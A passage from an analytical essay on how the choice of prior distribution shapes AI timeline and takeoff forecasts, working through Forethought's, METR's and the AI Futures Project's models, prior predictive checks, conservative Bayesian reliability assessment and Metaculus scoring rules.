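| Log-uniform, up to 10⁴³ | 20% | 2038 | 2030 |
| Flat in the double logarithm, up to 10⁴³ | 26% | 2035 | 2028 |
| Log-uniform, up to 10⁵³ | 13% | 2047 | 2035 |

Changing the assumed growth rate shifts the median of the log-uniform prior by eight years, while switching to a prior that is uniform in the double logarithm shifts it by only two or three. Raising the upper limit by ten orders of magnitude shifts the median by five to nine years, even though no developer could come close to either the original limit or the raised one.

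The limit is uncertain. Cotra's median for evolution was 10⁴¹, and a later estimate from thermodynamics put the total at no more than 2 × 10⁴⁰. Both figures leave out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. If simulating the surroundings of each of the 10²¹ worms took the equivalent of a modern graphics card, the total would rise by about seven orders of magnitude, to 10⁴⁸. The log-uniform prior gives the next four orders of magnitude a probability of 23% with the lowest of these limits and 16% with the highest.

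A hard limit also has a large effect late in the forecast. If a forecaster instead follows Cotra and puts 10% probability on requirements above the limit, the chance that the first order of magnitude is enough drops only from 5% to 4.5%. But if developers reach 10⁴² without success, the chance that the last order of magnitude below the limit is enough drops from 100% to 31%.

### Evidence for one scale over another

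A forecaster needs a reason to think compute is the right quantity before choosing a scale for it. Karnofsky addressed this when responding to the comparison with 20 watts. He would take an analysis based on power seriously if AI performance improved systematically with power use, if AI systems had reached insect-like abilities at about an insect's level of power use, and if there were no better measure, but he thought compute was a better one.

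The relation between compute and performance is also relevant to the choice of scale for the prior. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) plots OpenAI's total research compute from 2018 to 2025 alongside the length of the tasks its systems could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take people. On a log scale, both are approximately straight lines with nearly the same slope, so a tenfold increase in compute accompanied roughly a tenfold increase in task length. This supports thinking in ratios. But if a capability depends on completing tasks of some unknown length, the forecaster still needs a prior on that length, and the prior on compute is log-uniform only if the prior on task length is too.

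Past algorithmic savings are the most direct evidence, because the dispute was about how much less compute the most efficient workable method needs than a known compute-intensive one. The figures vary widely. The 44-fold saving on AlexNet is 1.6 orders of magnitude. Commercial software for a standard set of optimisation problems halved its running time on fixed hardware about every 13 months from 1996 to 2017, a saving of nearly six orders of magnitude. In chess, the saving depends on the target level of play. A modern program could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's compute, but the programs of 1995 could not reach the standard of 2015 with any realistic amount.

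All of these savings are far smaller than the ten orders of magnitude between 10⁴³ and 10³³. They don't refute the log-uniform prior, though, because they start from methods that people were already using, and repeating evolution would waste far more computing power.

A better test would use many problems for which researchers once knew that one amount of compute was enough and a smaller amount was not, and record how much compute the best method turned out to need. If the log-uniform prior is right, about half of these requirements should fall below the midpoint between the two limits on a log scale. When the limits are far apart, a prior flat in compute predicts that almost none will, so a few clear cases below the midpoint would be enough to reject it.

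Distinguishing the log-uniform prior from the double logarithm would be much harder. With limits of 10²³ and 10⁴³, the log-uniform prior predicts that 50% of the answers will fall below the midpoint of 10³³, while the double logarithm predicts 58%. It would take about 170 independent problems with limits like these for that difference to reach two standard errors. The collection would also need to include problems whose computing requirements researchers tried and failed to reduce, although such problems are less likely to appear in the published record.

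## Priors on the parameters of AI growth models

An estimate of the compute a capability requires can be used to forecast when that capability will arrive, but not how fast AI will improve afterwards. If AI systems take over AI research, each improvement might speed up the next. Forecasters model this feedback with equations from growth economics, and most of the unknowns in those equations are exponents and speed-ups, which have no unit. Forecasters therefore can't use the argument from changes of unit to choose priors for them.

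### A model of AI improving its own software

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) models AI progress with four uncertain parameters and gives a prior for each. The model starts when a company's AI systems can do all of its AI research. To make this concrete, it replaces every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. The company's compute stays constant from then on, so progress comes only from better software.

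Let S be the level of the software. A doubling of S is any improvement that helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would. The equation for the pace of progress then follows in four steps:

1. AI systems do the research, so the amount of research labour grows in proportion to S.
2. Doubling the labour multiplies the pace of progress by 2^p. The exponent p is below 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's efforts and share a fixed amount of compute for experiments.
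3. Improvements get harder to find as software gets better. Each doubling of S divides the pace by 2^β.
4. Each doubling of S therefore multiplies the time to the next doubling by 2^(β − p).

The returns to software research, r, equal p/β in this model. Substituting p/r for β gives

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. With p at 0.3, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before if r is 2, and 23% more if r is 0.5.

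Software can't improve forever, so the model sets a limit on the improvement. Each doubling lowers r by the same amount, until r reaches zero at the limit.

| Parameter | Lower bound | Median | Upper bound | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 | Log-uniform |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | Log-uniform |
| Effect of parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Log-uniform |
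| Distance to the limit, in orders of magnitude | 6 | 11 | 16 | Uniform |

Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every three months. With the median speed-up of 8, the first doubling takes about 11 days. If r starts at 1.2, the second doubling takes 97% as long, and the pace keeps rising for about 15 doublings, until r falls to 1.

To get a forecast, a computer draws the four parameters at random many times and runs the model on each draw. Progress is measured in years at the recent rate, when compute and software each contributed about half, so three years of progress means six years of software progress. The estimated chance of three years of progress within one year is 57%, and the chance of at least ten years of progress within one year is 18%. The chances of the same amounts within four months are 41% and 12%.

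Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and says that at most one significant figure deserves to be taken seriously.

### The chance that progress accelerates

The range for r runs from 0.4 to 3.6, and progress accelerates at first if r is above 1. Forethought spreads probability evenly over log r, so the chance of acceleration is

ln(3.6/1) / ln(3.6/0.4) = 58%

A forecaster could instead spread probability evenly over r. The part of the range above 1 is 2.6 units long out of 3.2, so the probability that r exceeds 1 is 81%.

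The equation contains 1/r, though, so a forecaster might prefer a uniform prior on 1/r. For a given p, 1/r is proportional to β, so this prior is the natural choice for someone uncertain about how quickly improvements get harder to find. Since 1/r ranges from 0.28 to 2.5 and progress accelerates only when 1/r is below 1, the probability of acceleration under this prior is about 33%.

The last two columns of the table give the model's results under each prior. These results are approximate because p is fixed at 0.3. With Forethought's own prior on r, the approximation gives 57% and 17%, close to the published figures.

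| Prior on r flat in | Median of r | Chance that r exceeds 1 | At least 3 years of progress in one | At least 10 years of progress in one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log r | 1.2 | 58% | 57% | 17% |
| r | 2.0 | 81% | 79% | 31% |
| 1/r | 0.72 | 33% | 32% | 7% |

All three rows use the same bounds, the same equation and the same priors on everything else, but a reader of the second row would expect explosive acceleration, and a reader of the third would expect progress to slow down.

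The log-uniform prior gives the same answer whether the forecaster writes the unknown as r or as 1/r, so nobody has to decide which is more basic. That makes it a sensible convention, but it does not show that 58% is right. If r and 1/r were truly symmetrical, the answer would be 50%. Forethought's range is not symmetrical in that way, because the reciprocal of its upper bound, 3.6, is 0.28, well below its lower bound of 0.4.

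### How much the evidence settles

The three rows have different medians. Epoch AI estimated that in computer vision, training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. Forethought got its median by adjusting this estimate step by step, rather than from a default rule.

| Adjustment | Estimate of r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
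| Better training also makes AI more capable, which counts as extra doublings | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
| No growth in compute for experiments | 3 |
| No new scales of hardware with easy gains left to find | 1.7 |
| Returns getting worse by 2030 as software nears its limit | 1.2 |

So a forecaster who accepts this evidence should reject the second and third rows of the earlier table, where the medians are 2.0 and 0.72, and has fewer base measures left to choose from.

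We can treat "there is a 50% chance that r is below 1.2" as a constraint and apply minimum divergence. The solution keeps the shape of the base measure on each side of 1.2 and rescales each side to total 50%. If the base measure is flat in r, for example, the interval from 1 to 1.2 gets a probability of 12.5%, because it is a quarter of the range below the median. Adding the 50% above 1.2 gives a 62.5% chance of acceleration.

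| Base measure, with the median of r fixed at 1.2 | Chance that r exceeds 1 | At least 3 years of progress in one | At least 10 years of progress in one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat in log r | 58% | 57% | 17% |
| Flat in r | 63% | 61% | 20% |
| Flat in 1/r | 55% | 53% | 14% |

The gap between the highest and lowest chance of acceleration shrinks from 49 percentage points to about 8. No prior with a median of 1.2 could put the chance below 50%. The base measure still affects the chance of the more extreme outcome, but much less than before.

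The forecast now depends mainly on the median, and several of the adjustments behind it are judgments. Doubling training efficiency lets researchers train a more capable system with the same compute, and Forethought had to decide how many doublings of S this was worth. Small machine-learning experiments suggested about 1.7, studies of human productivity suggested about 2.5, and Forethought used 2. With 1.7 and the other steps kept in proportion, the median of r would be 1.02 and the chance of acceleration 51%. With 2.5, they would be 1.5 and 68%. This decision changes the chance of acceleration by about twice as much as the choice among the three base measures does once the median is fixed.

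The adjustment for hardware uses the AlexNet study's 16-month halving time instead of Epoch AI's 9 months, because the AlexNet study held the level of performance fixed. This gives it a firmer basis than the step from 4 to 3, which no calculation supports.

Forethought also had to choose the bounds, and set them at three times the median and a third of it. If the factor were 2, the log-uniform prior would give a 63% chance of acceleration, and if it were 10, the chance would be 54%. Multiplying and dividing by 3 already treats r on a logarithmic scale. Someone who thought in terms of differences might have added and subtracted 0.8, which gives a uniform prior from 0.4 to 2.0. This prior has the same median and gives a 63% chance of acceleration, but it excludes the high values of r that produce the most dramatic results, so the chance of ten years of progress within one year falls below 10%.

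### Which parameters to sample

An appendix to the paper answers a related objection. Since r is p/β, a critic might say that β and p are more fundamental and that the computer should draw them independently. When it draws r and p instead, a high p implies a high β.

Forethought thinks this is appropriate given its evidence, which comes from comparing the growth rates of research inputs and software. The ratio of these rates is an estimate of r but provides little evidence about p or β separately. If the evidence shows that r is 2, for example, then learning that p is higher than expected should also raise the estimate of β, because otherwise r would no longer be 2.

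This defence seems right. Forethought's ranges for r and p imply that β lies between 0.04 and 1.5. If β had a log-uniform prior over that range, independent of p, r could be anything from 0.1 to 14.4, which extends far outside the range that the evidence supports. The chance of acceleration would then be 55%.

If every prior is log-uniform, the two schemes have the same base measure and differ only in their bounds. This is because log β is log p minus log r, so equal weight on log r and log p is also equal weight on log β and log p. If the priors were flat in the parameters themselves, the base measures would differ too. The appendix explains which quantities to draw independently, but it leaves open whether to spread the probability over r, log r or 1/r.

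### The initial speed-up

The same difficulty affects the initial speed-up, which the model uses to set the first doubling time. Suppose r stayed at exactly 1, so that the pace never changed. Three years of progress would then take a year or less if software progress were at least 6 times its recent pace. For a speed-up between 2 and 32, the chance that it is at least 6 is 60% under the log-uniform prior, 87% under a prior that is flat in the speed-up, and 29% under a prior that is flat in the doubling time.

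The effect is smaller when r also varies, because a high r makes up for a slow start. The chance of three years of progress within one year is about 64% with a flat prior on the speed-up and 50% with a flat prior on the doubling time, compared with 57% in the original.

Forethought had estimates of 10, 21 and 28 from surveys of AI researchers, depending on the questions and the calculation, and an estimate of 15 from a simple economic model. Forethought chose a median of 8, below all of these, partly because earlier AI systems would already have made the easiest improvements. The prior is therefore deliberately cautious, and a reader who took it for a neutral default would misread the forecast.

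### The distance to the limit

Forethought used a uniform prior between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude for the distance to the limit. A prior that is uniform in orders of magnitude is log-uniform in the efficiency factor, the number of times more efficient that software could become, so this choice is consistent with the log-uniform priors on the other parameters.

In this model, ten years of progress spans about 10 orders of magnitude, so it is impossible if the limit is less than about 10 orders of magnitude away.

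| Prior on the distance flat in | Chance that the limit is more than 10 orders of magnitude away | At least 10 years of progress in one |
|---|---|---|
| Orders of magnitude | 60% | 17% |
| The logarithm of the number of orders of magnitude | 48% | 13% |
| The efficiency factor | Nearly 100% | 38% |

The last row is implausible for the same reason as a prior flat in compute. Choosing between the first two rows is harder. Forethought applied a logarithmic scale to r and p, which have no unit. Doing the same with the number of orders of magnitude would give the second row.

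The 6 and the 16 are sums of two estimates, 2 + 4 and 6 + 10 orders of magnitude. Forethought first assumed that the first AI able to do all the research would take 2 to 6 orders of magnitude more compute to train than a human brain uses in learning. It then listed seven ways to improve on human learning, such as more data, better data and freedom from the brain's physical constraints. Multiplying the seven low estimates gives a factor of about 10⁴, and multiplying the high ones gives 10¹⁴. Forethought found the high figure extreme and suspected some double counting, so it reduced it to 10¹⁰.

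The sum of two independent, uniformly distributed quantities is more likely to fall near the middle of its range than near either end. For example, if the gap to human learning is equally likely to be anywhere from 2 to 6 orders of magnitude, and the further gap is independently equally likely to be anywhere from 4 to 10, the total has a 67% chance of exceeding 10. A uniform distribution from 6 to 16 would give 60%.

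Applying the prior to each of the seven improvements separately makes a bigger difference. Their combined effect can be as small as 10⁴ only if all seven are at the bottom of their ranges. With an independent log-uniform prior on each, the chance that the limit is more than 10 orders of magnitude away rises to about 94%. This figure is too high, because it leaves out Forethought's correction for double counting and the seven estimates are probably not independent. Still, the level of detail at which a forecaster applies a default prior can matter more than whether the prior is flat or logarithmic. This is the same problem as choosing how to list the possibilities for life near Sirius, except that here one quantity is split into seven.

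Forethought describes this parameter as a matter of considerable guesswork and singles it out when warning that poor inputs lead to poor outputs.

### METR's simpler model

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a model in February 2026 with only eight parameters. It forecasts when AI will be able to do 99% of the work of AI research. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, software improves according to

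dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1 − β)

where L is human labour, C is compute and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. Humans work only on the remaining tasks, so their labour on each one grows as f rises. The fraction f follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute increases. A parameter v determines how steep the curve is: effective compute has to grow by a factor of e^(1/v) to raise f from 50% to 73%.

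Most of the inputs have triangular priors. A triangular prior peaks somewhere between its bounds and falls linearly to zero at each end, so it puts more probability on the middle of the range than a uniform prior does.

| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| 1/v, the slowness of automation | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| β, how quickly software improvements get harder | 0.3 to 1 |
| Fraction of tasks automated in January 2026 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
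| Labour's share of research, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Combined returns to labour and compute, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |

METR calls the assumptions educated guesses, taken from other models and from asking around, and the whole project took about 15 hours. The date of 99% automation depends most on β and 1/v, and high values of either delay it. The other parameters have modest effects. Labour's share matters little because automation increases labour while companies buy more compute, so research speeds up regardless of which input is more important.

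The range for 1/v is wider than it looks because it is on a logarithmic scale. Going from 50% to 99% automation takes a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute if 1/v is 1.5, and a 240-million-fold increase if it is 4.2. A prior that is flat in 1/v is therefore log-uniform in the effective compute still needed, which is the usual choice for compute thresholds.

METR found that slow automation delays the date to 2036 only if 1/v is above 3.6. A triangular distribution that peaks midway between the bounds of 1/v gives a 10% chance of that. If the distribution covers the same range but peaks midway between the bounds of v, the chance is 2%. One colleague thought that 1/v should be at least 2.1, and using that as the lower bound raises the 10% chance to 16%.

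METR's ranges also imply a much lower value of r than Forethought's. In METR's model, r corresponds to α/β, which is about 0.33 when every parameter is at the middle of its range and can't exceed 1.2, Forethought's median. Part of the gap comes from definitions, because Forethought counts each doubling of training efficiency as about two doublings of software. Doubling METR's figure to adjust for this gives 0.65, still well below 1. The disagreement about the parameters is therefore about as large as the differences that come from changing the base measure.

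### The AI Futures Model

METR wrote its model as an alternative to the AI Futures Model, a 33-parameter model from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. One milestone in the AI Futures Model is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original version of the AI Futures Model used METR's measurements of time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive.

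The forecast depended heavily on whether each doubling of the time horizon would be easier than the last. According to METR, changing the parameter for this could move the forecast date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The time horizon grows exponentially with effective compute if the parameter is exactly 1, and faster than exponentially if it is below 1.

On the AI Futures Project's blog, a reader trained in physics objected to assuming faster-than-exponential growth, partly because an exponential trend is "the maximal-entropy trend" and so usually the right choice. One of the forecasters agreed that exponential trends are far more common but thought this case was different because AI should eventually outperform humans on tasks of any length.

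Maximum entropy does not establish that the trend is exponential, though it may be. The rule selects a probability distribution, and an exponential trend corresponds to a single value of the parameter. Unless the forecaster already knows that value, maximum entropy spreads probability over a range of values, just as all the priors on r above give zero probability to r being exactly 1. Maximum entropy does give random changes around an exponential trend if the forecaster knows only the average and variance of the yearly change in the logarithm of the time horizon, and uses a base measure flat in those changes. If the forecaster instead knows the average and variance of the yearly change in the time horizon itself, the same method gives random changes around a straight line.

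By 2026 the forecasters were looking for other ways to predict when the Automated Coder would arrive. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reported that the median of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Each forecaster then chose how much weight to give each method.

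A simplified version of the uplift method has three parameters. Kokotajlo's medians were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

The wait depends most on the current uplift. Kokotajlo considered 1.04 roughly a lower bound, and a survey of Anthropic's employees gave an average of 4. With the other two parameters at his medians, the wait is 44 months if the current uplift is 1.04 and 13 months if it is 4. Raising the Automated Coder's uplift to 32, the median in the full model, adds less than four months.

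If someone knew only that the current uplift was between 1.04 and 4, the choice of base measure would have a large effect, because the model works with uplift minus 1.

| Prior on current uplift flat in | Chance that uplift is below 1.4 | Median wait for the Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift | 12% | 18 months |
| Logarithm of uplift | 22% | 21 months |
| Logarithm of uplift minus 1 | 53% | 29 months |

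Uplift can't easily be far below 1.04, but lowering its lower bound from 1.04 to 1.004 makes the smallest value of uplift minus 1 ten times smaller, so the last prior is very sensitive to that bound. Kokotajlo's median of 2 is close to the median in the second row, although he reached it by weighing surveys, an experiment and a colleague's private estimate.

The three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. But the same few people chose the parameters for all three, and the AI Futures Project acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Eli Lifland saw the simplified model's output before he set his uplift parameters. A default prior would at least prevent this kind of bias, if the forecaster fixed the base measure before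 seeing the results.

METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive of their August distributions, Kokotajlo's, had put less than a 4% chance on a factor that high by November.

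The forecasters kept the existing priors and discarded every simulation that did not match the new estimate, which is an approximate way of applying Bayes' theorem. This brought the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that would make a company's human researchers unnecessary, to February 2027. When they also required a factor of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later, because the simulations that met this requirement had slower growth. Taking other methods into account, all of the forecasters now expect this milestone in 2027.

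Filtering makes the forecast depend on the tails of the priors. If less than 4% of the simulations reach a factor of 1.7, those that do come from combinations of parameters that the forecasters had considered unlikely. People who choose a prior by guessing its median and a plausible range usually give little thought to its tails. The base measure also affects how probable extreme values are. In the Forethought model, the chance that r exceeds 3 is 8% if the prior is flat in log r, 19% if it is flat in r and 2.5% if it is flat in 1/r.

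Filtering also can't correct a wrong equation, since every simulation it keeps uses that equation. Lifland and colleagues considered different parameter values and changes to the model as explanations for their error, but could not firmly conclude which was responsible.

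## Checking a default prior and reporting its effect

Before any evidence arrives, a forecaster can run the same model with several priors and compare the results to see how much the default prior matters.

Suppose someone wants to know whether AI software will become 1,000 times more efficient within four years, so that the same performance needs a thousandth of the compute. They assume steady growth, and know only that the doubling time of efficiency is between three months and two years. A 1,000-fold gain takes about ten doublings, so it will happen within four years if efficiency doubles at least 2.5 times a year.

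### A five-step check

1. List the variables in which people write the quantity. For growth, these include the doubling time, the number of doublings per year, and the factor by which efficiency grows each year.
2. Recompute the forecast with a flat prior in each variable, and in its logarithm if the variable is positive.
3. Simulate what each prior implies about things people can observe, and reject any prior with absurd implications.
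4. Move the bounds.
5. Report the spread next to the headline number.

The first column of figures in the table comes from step 2, the next two from step 4, and the last from step 3.

| Prior flat in | 1,000-fold gain within four years | Same, if doubling could take up to four years | Same, if doubling could take as little as two months | Million-fold gain within seven years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
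| Doubling time | 9% | 4% | 13% | 6% |
| Logarithm of doubling time | 23% | 17% | 35% | 16% |
| Doublings per year | 43% | 40% | 64% | 33% |
| Yearly growth factor | 71% | 70% | 93% | 60% |

The values in the first column range from 9% to 71%, so the base measure largely determines the forecast. If they had varied by only a few percentage points, the forecaster could have stopped there.

Statisticians call step 3 a prior predictive check. The prior that is flat in the yearly growth factor gives a 60% chance that a training run costing $10 million today will cost $10 or less in seven years at constant compute prices, which is at least a million-fold reduction. The compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold in seven years, and commercial optimisation software took 21 years to achieve a nearly million-fold saving. Most forecasters would therefore reject this prior. Davidson used the same kind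 of check to reject Laplace's rule, which implied a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research.

A forecaster who uses the AlexNet figure both to reject some priors and to update the rest counts the same evidence twice. A forecaster who keeps rejecting priors until the answer looks right is also just reporting their own opinion. It helps to write down the observable quantities and their plausible limits before looking at the forecast.

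Moving the bounds shows where a prior concentrates its probability. With the prior that is flat in the growth factor, a slower minimum rate hardly changes the forecast, but a faster maximum rate raises it from 71% to 93%, because most of the prior's probability is near the fast end. A more serious warning sign is a forecast that keeps approaching 0% or 100% as a bound moves out. The chance of an AI failure in a million uses did this when the floor on the failure rate was lowered.

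When a model has several unknown parameters, changing one prior at a time can miss cases where changes to two or more priors shift the forecast in the same direction. Four parameters with three candidate priors each give 81 combinations, which a computer can run quickly for most forecasting models.

In this example, a forecaster could report, "23%, from a log-uniform prior on doubling times of 3 to 24 months; 9% to 43% across the variables that passed the check." The range depends on which variables are listed in step 1. A prior that is flat in the tenth power of the growth factor would give almost 100%, so the list should contain only variables that people have a reason to use. All the runs assume steady growth, so none of them would reveal an error in that assumption.

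### Averaging the priors

If a spread from 9% to 43% is too wide to use, the forecaster can average over the base measures. Equal weights on the three surviving priors give 25%, a single number that can go into a larger model. The forecaster can also update the weights as evidence arrives. Davidson did this when he reduced the weight of rules that had made AGI by 2020 likely.

Without such evidence, choosing the weights raises the original problem again, as it did for Bertrand's chord. For example, including the rejected prior raises the average to 36%.

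The forecaster must also choose how to average. One forecast of catastrophe from out-of-control AI combined survey answers into many simulated cases. The risk was below 1% in about a third of the cases and above 35% in about 8% of them. The geometric mean of the odds corresponded to a risk of 1.6%, but the arithmetic mean of the probabilities was 9.65%.

A critic of that forecast considered a bet whose chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, with equal probability. Someone who takes many such bets wins 25% of them, which is the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean of the odds gives 9%, so anyone relying on it would turn down good bets. The critic was right about this case, because the overall chance of winning is the probability-weighted arithmetic mean of the possible chances. The geometric mean of the odds may work better for a different task, pooling the opinions of several forecasters.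 The forecast's author replied that neither mean was a good substitute for the whole distribution.

### Reporting a set of priors

A forecaster can instead keep all the surviving priors and report the range of answers. Salako and Muhammad (2025) explain in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that, in robust Bayesian analysis, ignorance about the prior may be acceptable if the gap between the highest and lowest answers is small enough.

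A wide range can still be useful. If a company would change its plans for any probability above 5%, then 9% and 43% lead to the same decision, and the company doesn't have to choose between the priors. If its threshold is 30%, the company can see from the range that its decision depends on the choice of prior, which the evidence has not settled.

However, a later calculation that needs a single probability can't use a range, and ranges for several inputs can combine into a range so wide that it excludes almost nothing. A range may also be narrow only because the forecaster considered similar priors.

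### Worst-case bounds

Engineers who assess safety-critical software sometimes go further and use only the least favourable answer. *Conservative Bayesian inference* is the name for this method. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains its appeal: an ordinary prior should capture all of a person's beliefs and nothing more, which is hard to achieve for a continuous failure rate. The conservative method asks for less:

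1. The assessor divides the possible failure rates into a few ranges and states a probability for each.
2. They consider every prior that agrees with those probabilities, however it spreads them within the ranges.
3. They update each prior on the test results by Bayes' theorem.
4. They take the result that gives the least support to the claim that the software is reliable.

The claim might be that the failure rate is below some limit, as in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), or that the software will survive a certain number of future uses.

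Salako and Muhammad studied the second kind of claim. In one example, an assessor wants a 99% probability that a program will handle its next 46 uses without failure. Under a uniform prior on the failure rate, the assessor needs 4,602 tests without a failure. The conservative assessor takes from the uniform prior only the probabilities of three ranges for the failure rate: below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. This assessor needs 46,861 tests without a failure, about ten times as many. If one test fails, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320.

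The worst-case prior puts the whole probability of each range on a single value. A high failure rate would barely weaken the claim, because thousands of failure-free tests would rule it out, and a very low rate would cause few future failures. The least favourable rate is low enough to be consistent with the tests but high enough to create an appreciable risk of failure in the next 46 uses. Here it is about 1 in 4,200, and the worst-case prior gives it 99.99% of the probability. Such a prior is a cautious reading of the few beliefs the assessor has stated and, as Salako and Muhammad explain, does not represent what the assessor believes.

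Those stated beliefs still depend on a base measure. The uniform prior puts 99.99% of its probability on failure rates above 1 in 10,000, and the conservative assessor accepts that figure. The table compares the uniform prior's probabilities with those from a log-uniform prior with a floor of one in a billion, using the same three ranges and claim.

| Source of the probabilities | Clean tests needed with the full prior | Clean tests needed in the worst case |
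|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| Log-uniform prior | About 300 | About 1,300 |

The worst case under the log-uniform probabilities requires fewer tests than the ordinary calculation under the uniform prior. A developer could therefore choose probabilities that give an easy standard and still call the method conservative.

The number of tests required also depends on the boundaries between the ranges. With the uniform prior's probabilities, moving the upper boundary from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000 lowers the number from 46,861 to about 39,300, but moving the boundary further, to 1 in 100,000, raises the number to 40,440. If the assessor uses only two ranges and sees a single failure, the lower bound on future reliability is zero, no matter how many tests succeed. Salako and Muhammad defend this result on the grounds that the assessor has stated nothing that rules out a program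 that nearly always fails.

They also stress that the method is conservative only relative to a claim. The prior that is worst for 46 future uses is not the worst for 1,000. This method guards against accepting one particular claim too easily, whereas the minimax argument for maximum entropy guarded against a bad expected score. It therefore suits a regulator who must accept or reject a product. It is less suitable for a forecast where errors in either direction do harm, such as the date of a new AI capability, because the worst case for one decision may be the best case for another.

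### Learning the prior from similar quantities

The remaining remedy is to replace the default with an empirical prior, a distribution estimated from similar past quantities. Davidson's reference classes are an example. Other people can check the records behind such a prior and add cases, which they can't do with an appeal to symmetry.

The difficulties are deciding which cases are similar and allowing for the failures that records tend to omit.

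When there are few cases, the forecast again depends on the choice of variable. Suppose five comparable projects took 3, 6, 12, 24 and 48 years. A forecaster could fit a bell curve to the durations or to their logarithms. The first curve gives the next project less than a 1 in 200,000 chance of taking more than 100 years, and the second gives it about a 3% chance. A prior predictive check rules out the first curve, because it also gives a 15% chance of a negative duration. But the check doesn't show that the second curve has the right tail, and five cases are too few to show it. An empirical prior is most convincing when there are dozens of relevant cases and the forecast concerns the middle of their range.

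### How forecasting platforms choose a scale

Platforms that collect forecasts of continuous quantities also choose a base measure. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* sets out the rules of a public platform where anyone can forecast. Its scores are based on the log score, which is the logarithmic loss with its sign reversed, so that higher is better. The Baseline score compares this with the log score of a flat distribution. For a question with fixed limits at both ends, it is

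100 × [ln p(outcome) − ln b(outcome)] / 2

where p is the forecaster's density and b is the flat one.

Suppose the question has a range of 1 to 10,000 and the outcome is 100. A log-uniform forecast has a density of 1/(100 · ln 10,000), or 0.00109, at that point. A baseline that is flat in the number has a density of 1/9,999, or 0.0001. The forecaster gains

ln(0.00109/0.0001) ≈ 2.4

which is worth about 119 points. Against a baseline that is flat in the logarithm, the same forecast is identical to the baseline and earns nothing. By comparison, the average Baseline score on continuous questions was 13 as of November 2023. If the outcome had been 5,000, the log-uniform forecast would have lost about 76 points against the first baseline and still scored zero against the second.

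Which baseline applies depends on how the question's author sets it up. Metaculus converts every continuous question to an internal scale from 0 to 1. On an ordinary question, equal steps on this scale are equal steps in the number. On a log-scaled question, they are equal steps in

log(x − z)

where z is a "zero point" that comes with the question. The baseline density is 1 on the internal scale, so on log-scaled questions the baseline is flat in this logarithm.

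The baseline is log-uniform when z is 0, and other values of z give other base measures. For a number between 1 and 100, setting z to −10 gives a 26% chance of a value below 10, as does one of Frank and Smith's intermediate measures. For a question about coding uplift, setting z to 1 would make the baseline uniform in log(uplift − 1).

The scale also limits which forecasts people can submit. Metaculus divides the range into 200 equal steps and allows at most 20% of the probability in any one of them. On a linear scale from 1 to 10,000, a log-uniform forecast would put 43% in the first step, so the platform could not record it accurately. The 119 points are calculated from the exact densities, without applying this limit.

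Changing the variable does not change the difference between two forecasters' log scores, because it multiplies both densities by the same factor and so shifts both scores by the same amount. The platform's Peer score averages a forecaster's differences from everyone else, so it does not depend on the scale, with one exception.

The exception is a small flat density of 0.01, or 1% of the probability spread evenly over the question's scale, that the platform mixes into every forecast to prevent extreme scores. Suppose forecaster A submits the log-uniform forecast, B is certain that the value exceeds 1,000, and the outcome is 100. Without the added density, B's log score would be minus infinity on either scale. With it, A beats B by 4.6 if the question is log-scaled and by 7.0 if it is linear. The effect is much smaller when both forecasts give the outcome a reasonable density. For example,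 a log-uniform forecast beats a uniform one by 2.3 on the log scale and 2.4 on the linear scale.

### Forecasts drawn on a log scale

Forecasters may also draw a different distribution when they see a different axis. McAndrew, Majumder and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak*, collected 1,275 forecasts from 442 people on Metaculus between May and July 2022. The six questions covered case numbers, spread to new countries and US states, and whether the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. Some of the numerical questions used a log scale and others a linear one.

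Forecasts on the log scale had long tails towards high numbers. A curve that looks reasonable on a logarithmic axis can be heavily skewed on a linear one. For example, a bell curve on a log axis might be centred on 1,000 cases, with a standard deviation of a factor of 3. Its density per case peaks at about 300 cases, its mean is about 1,800, and it gives a 5% chance of more than 6,000.

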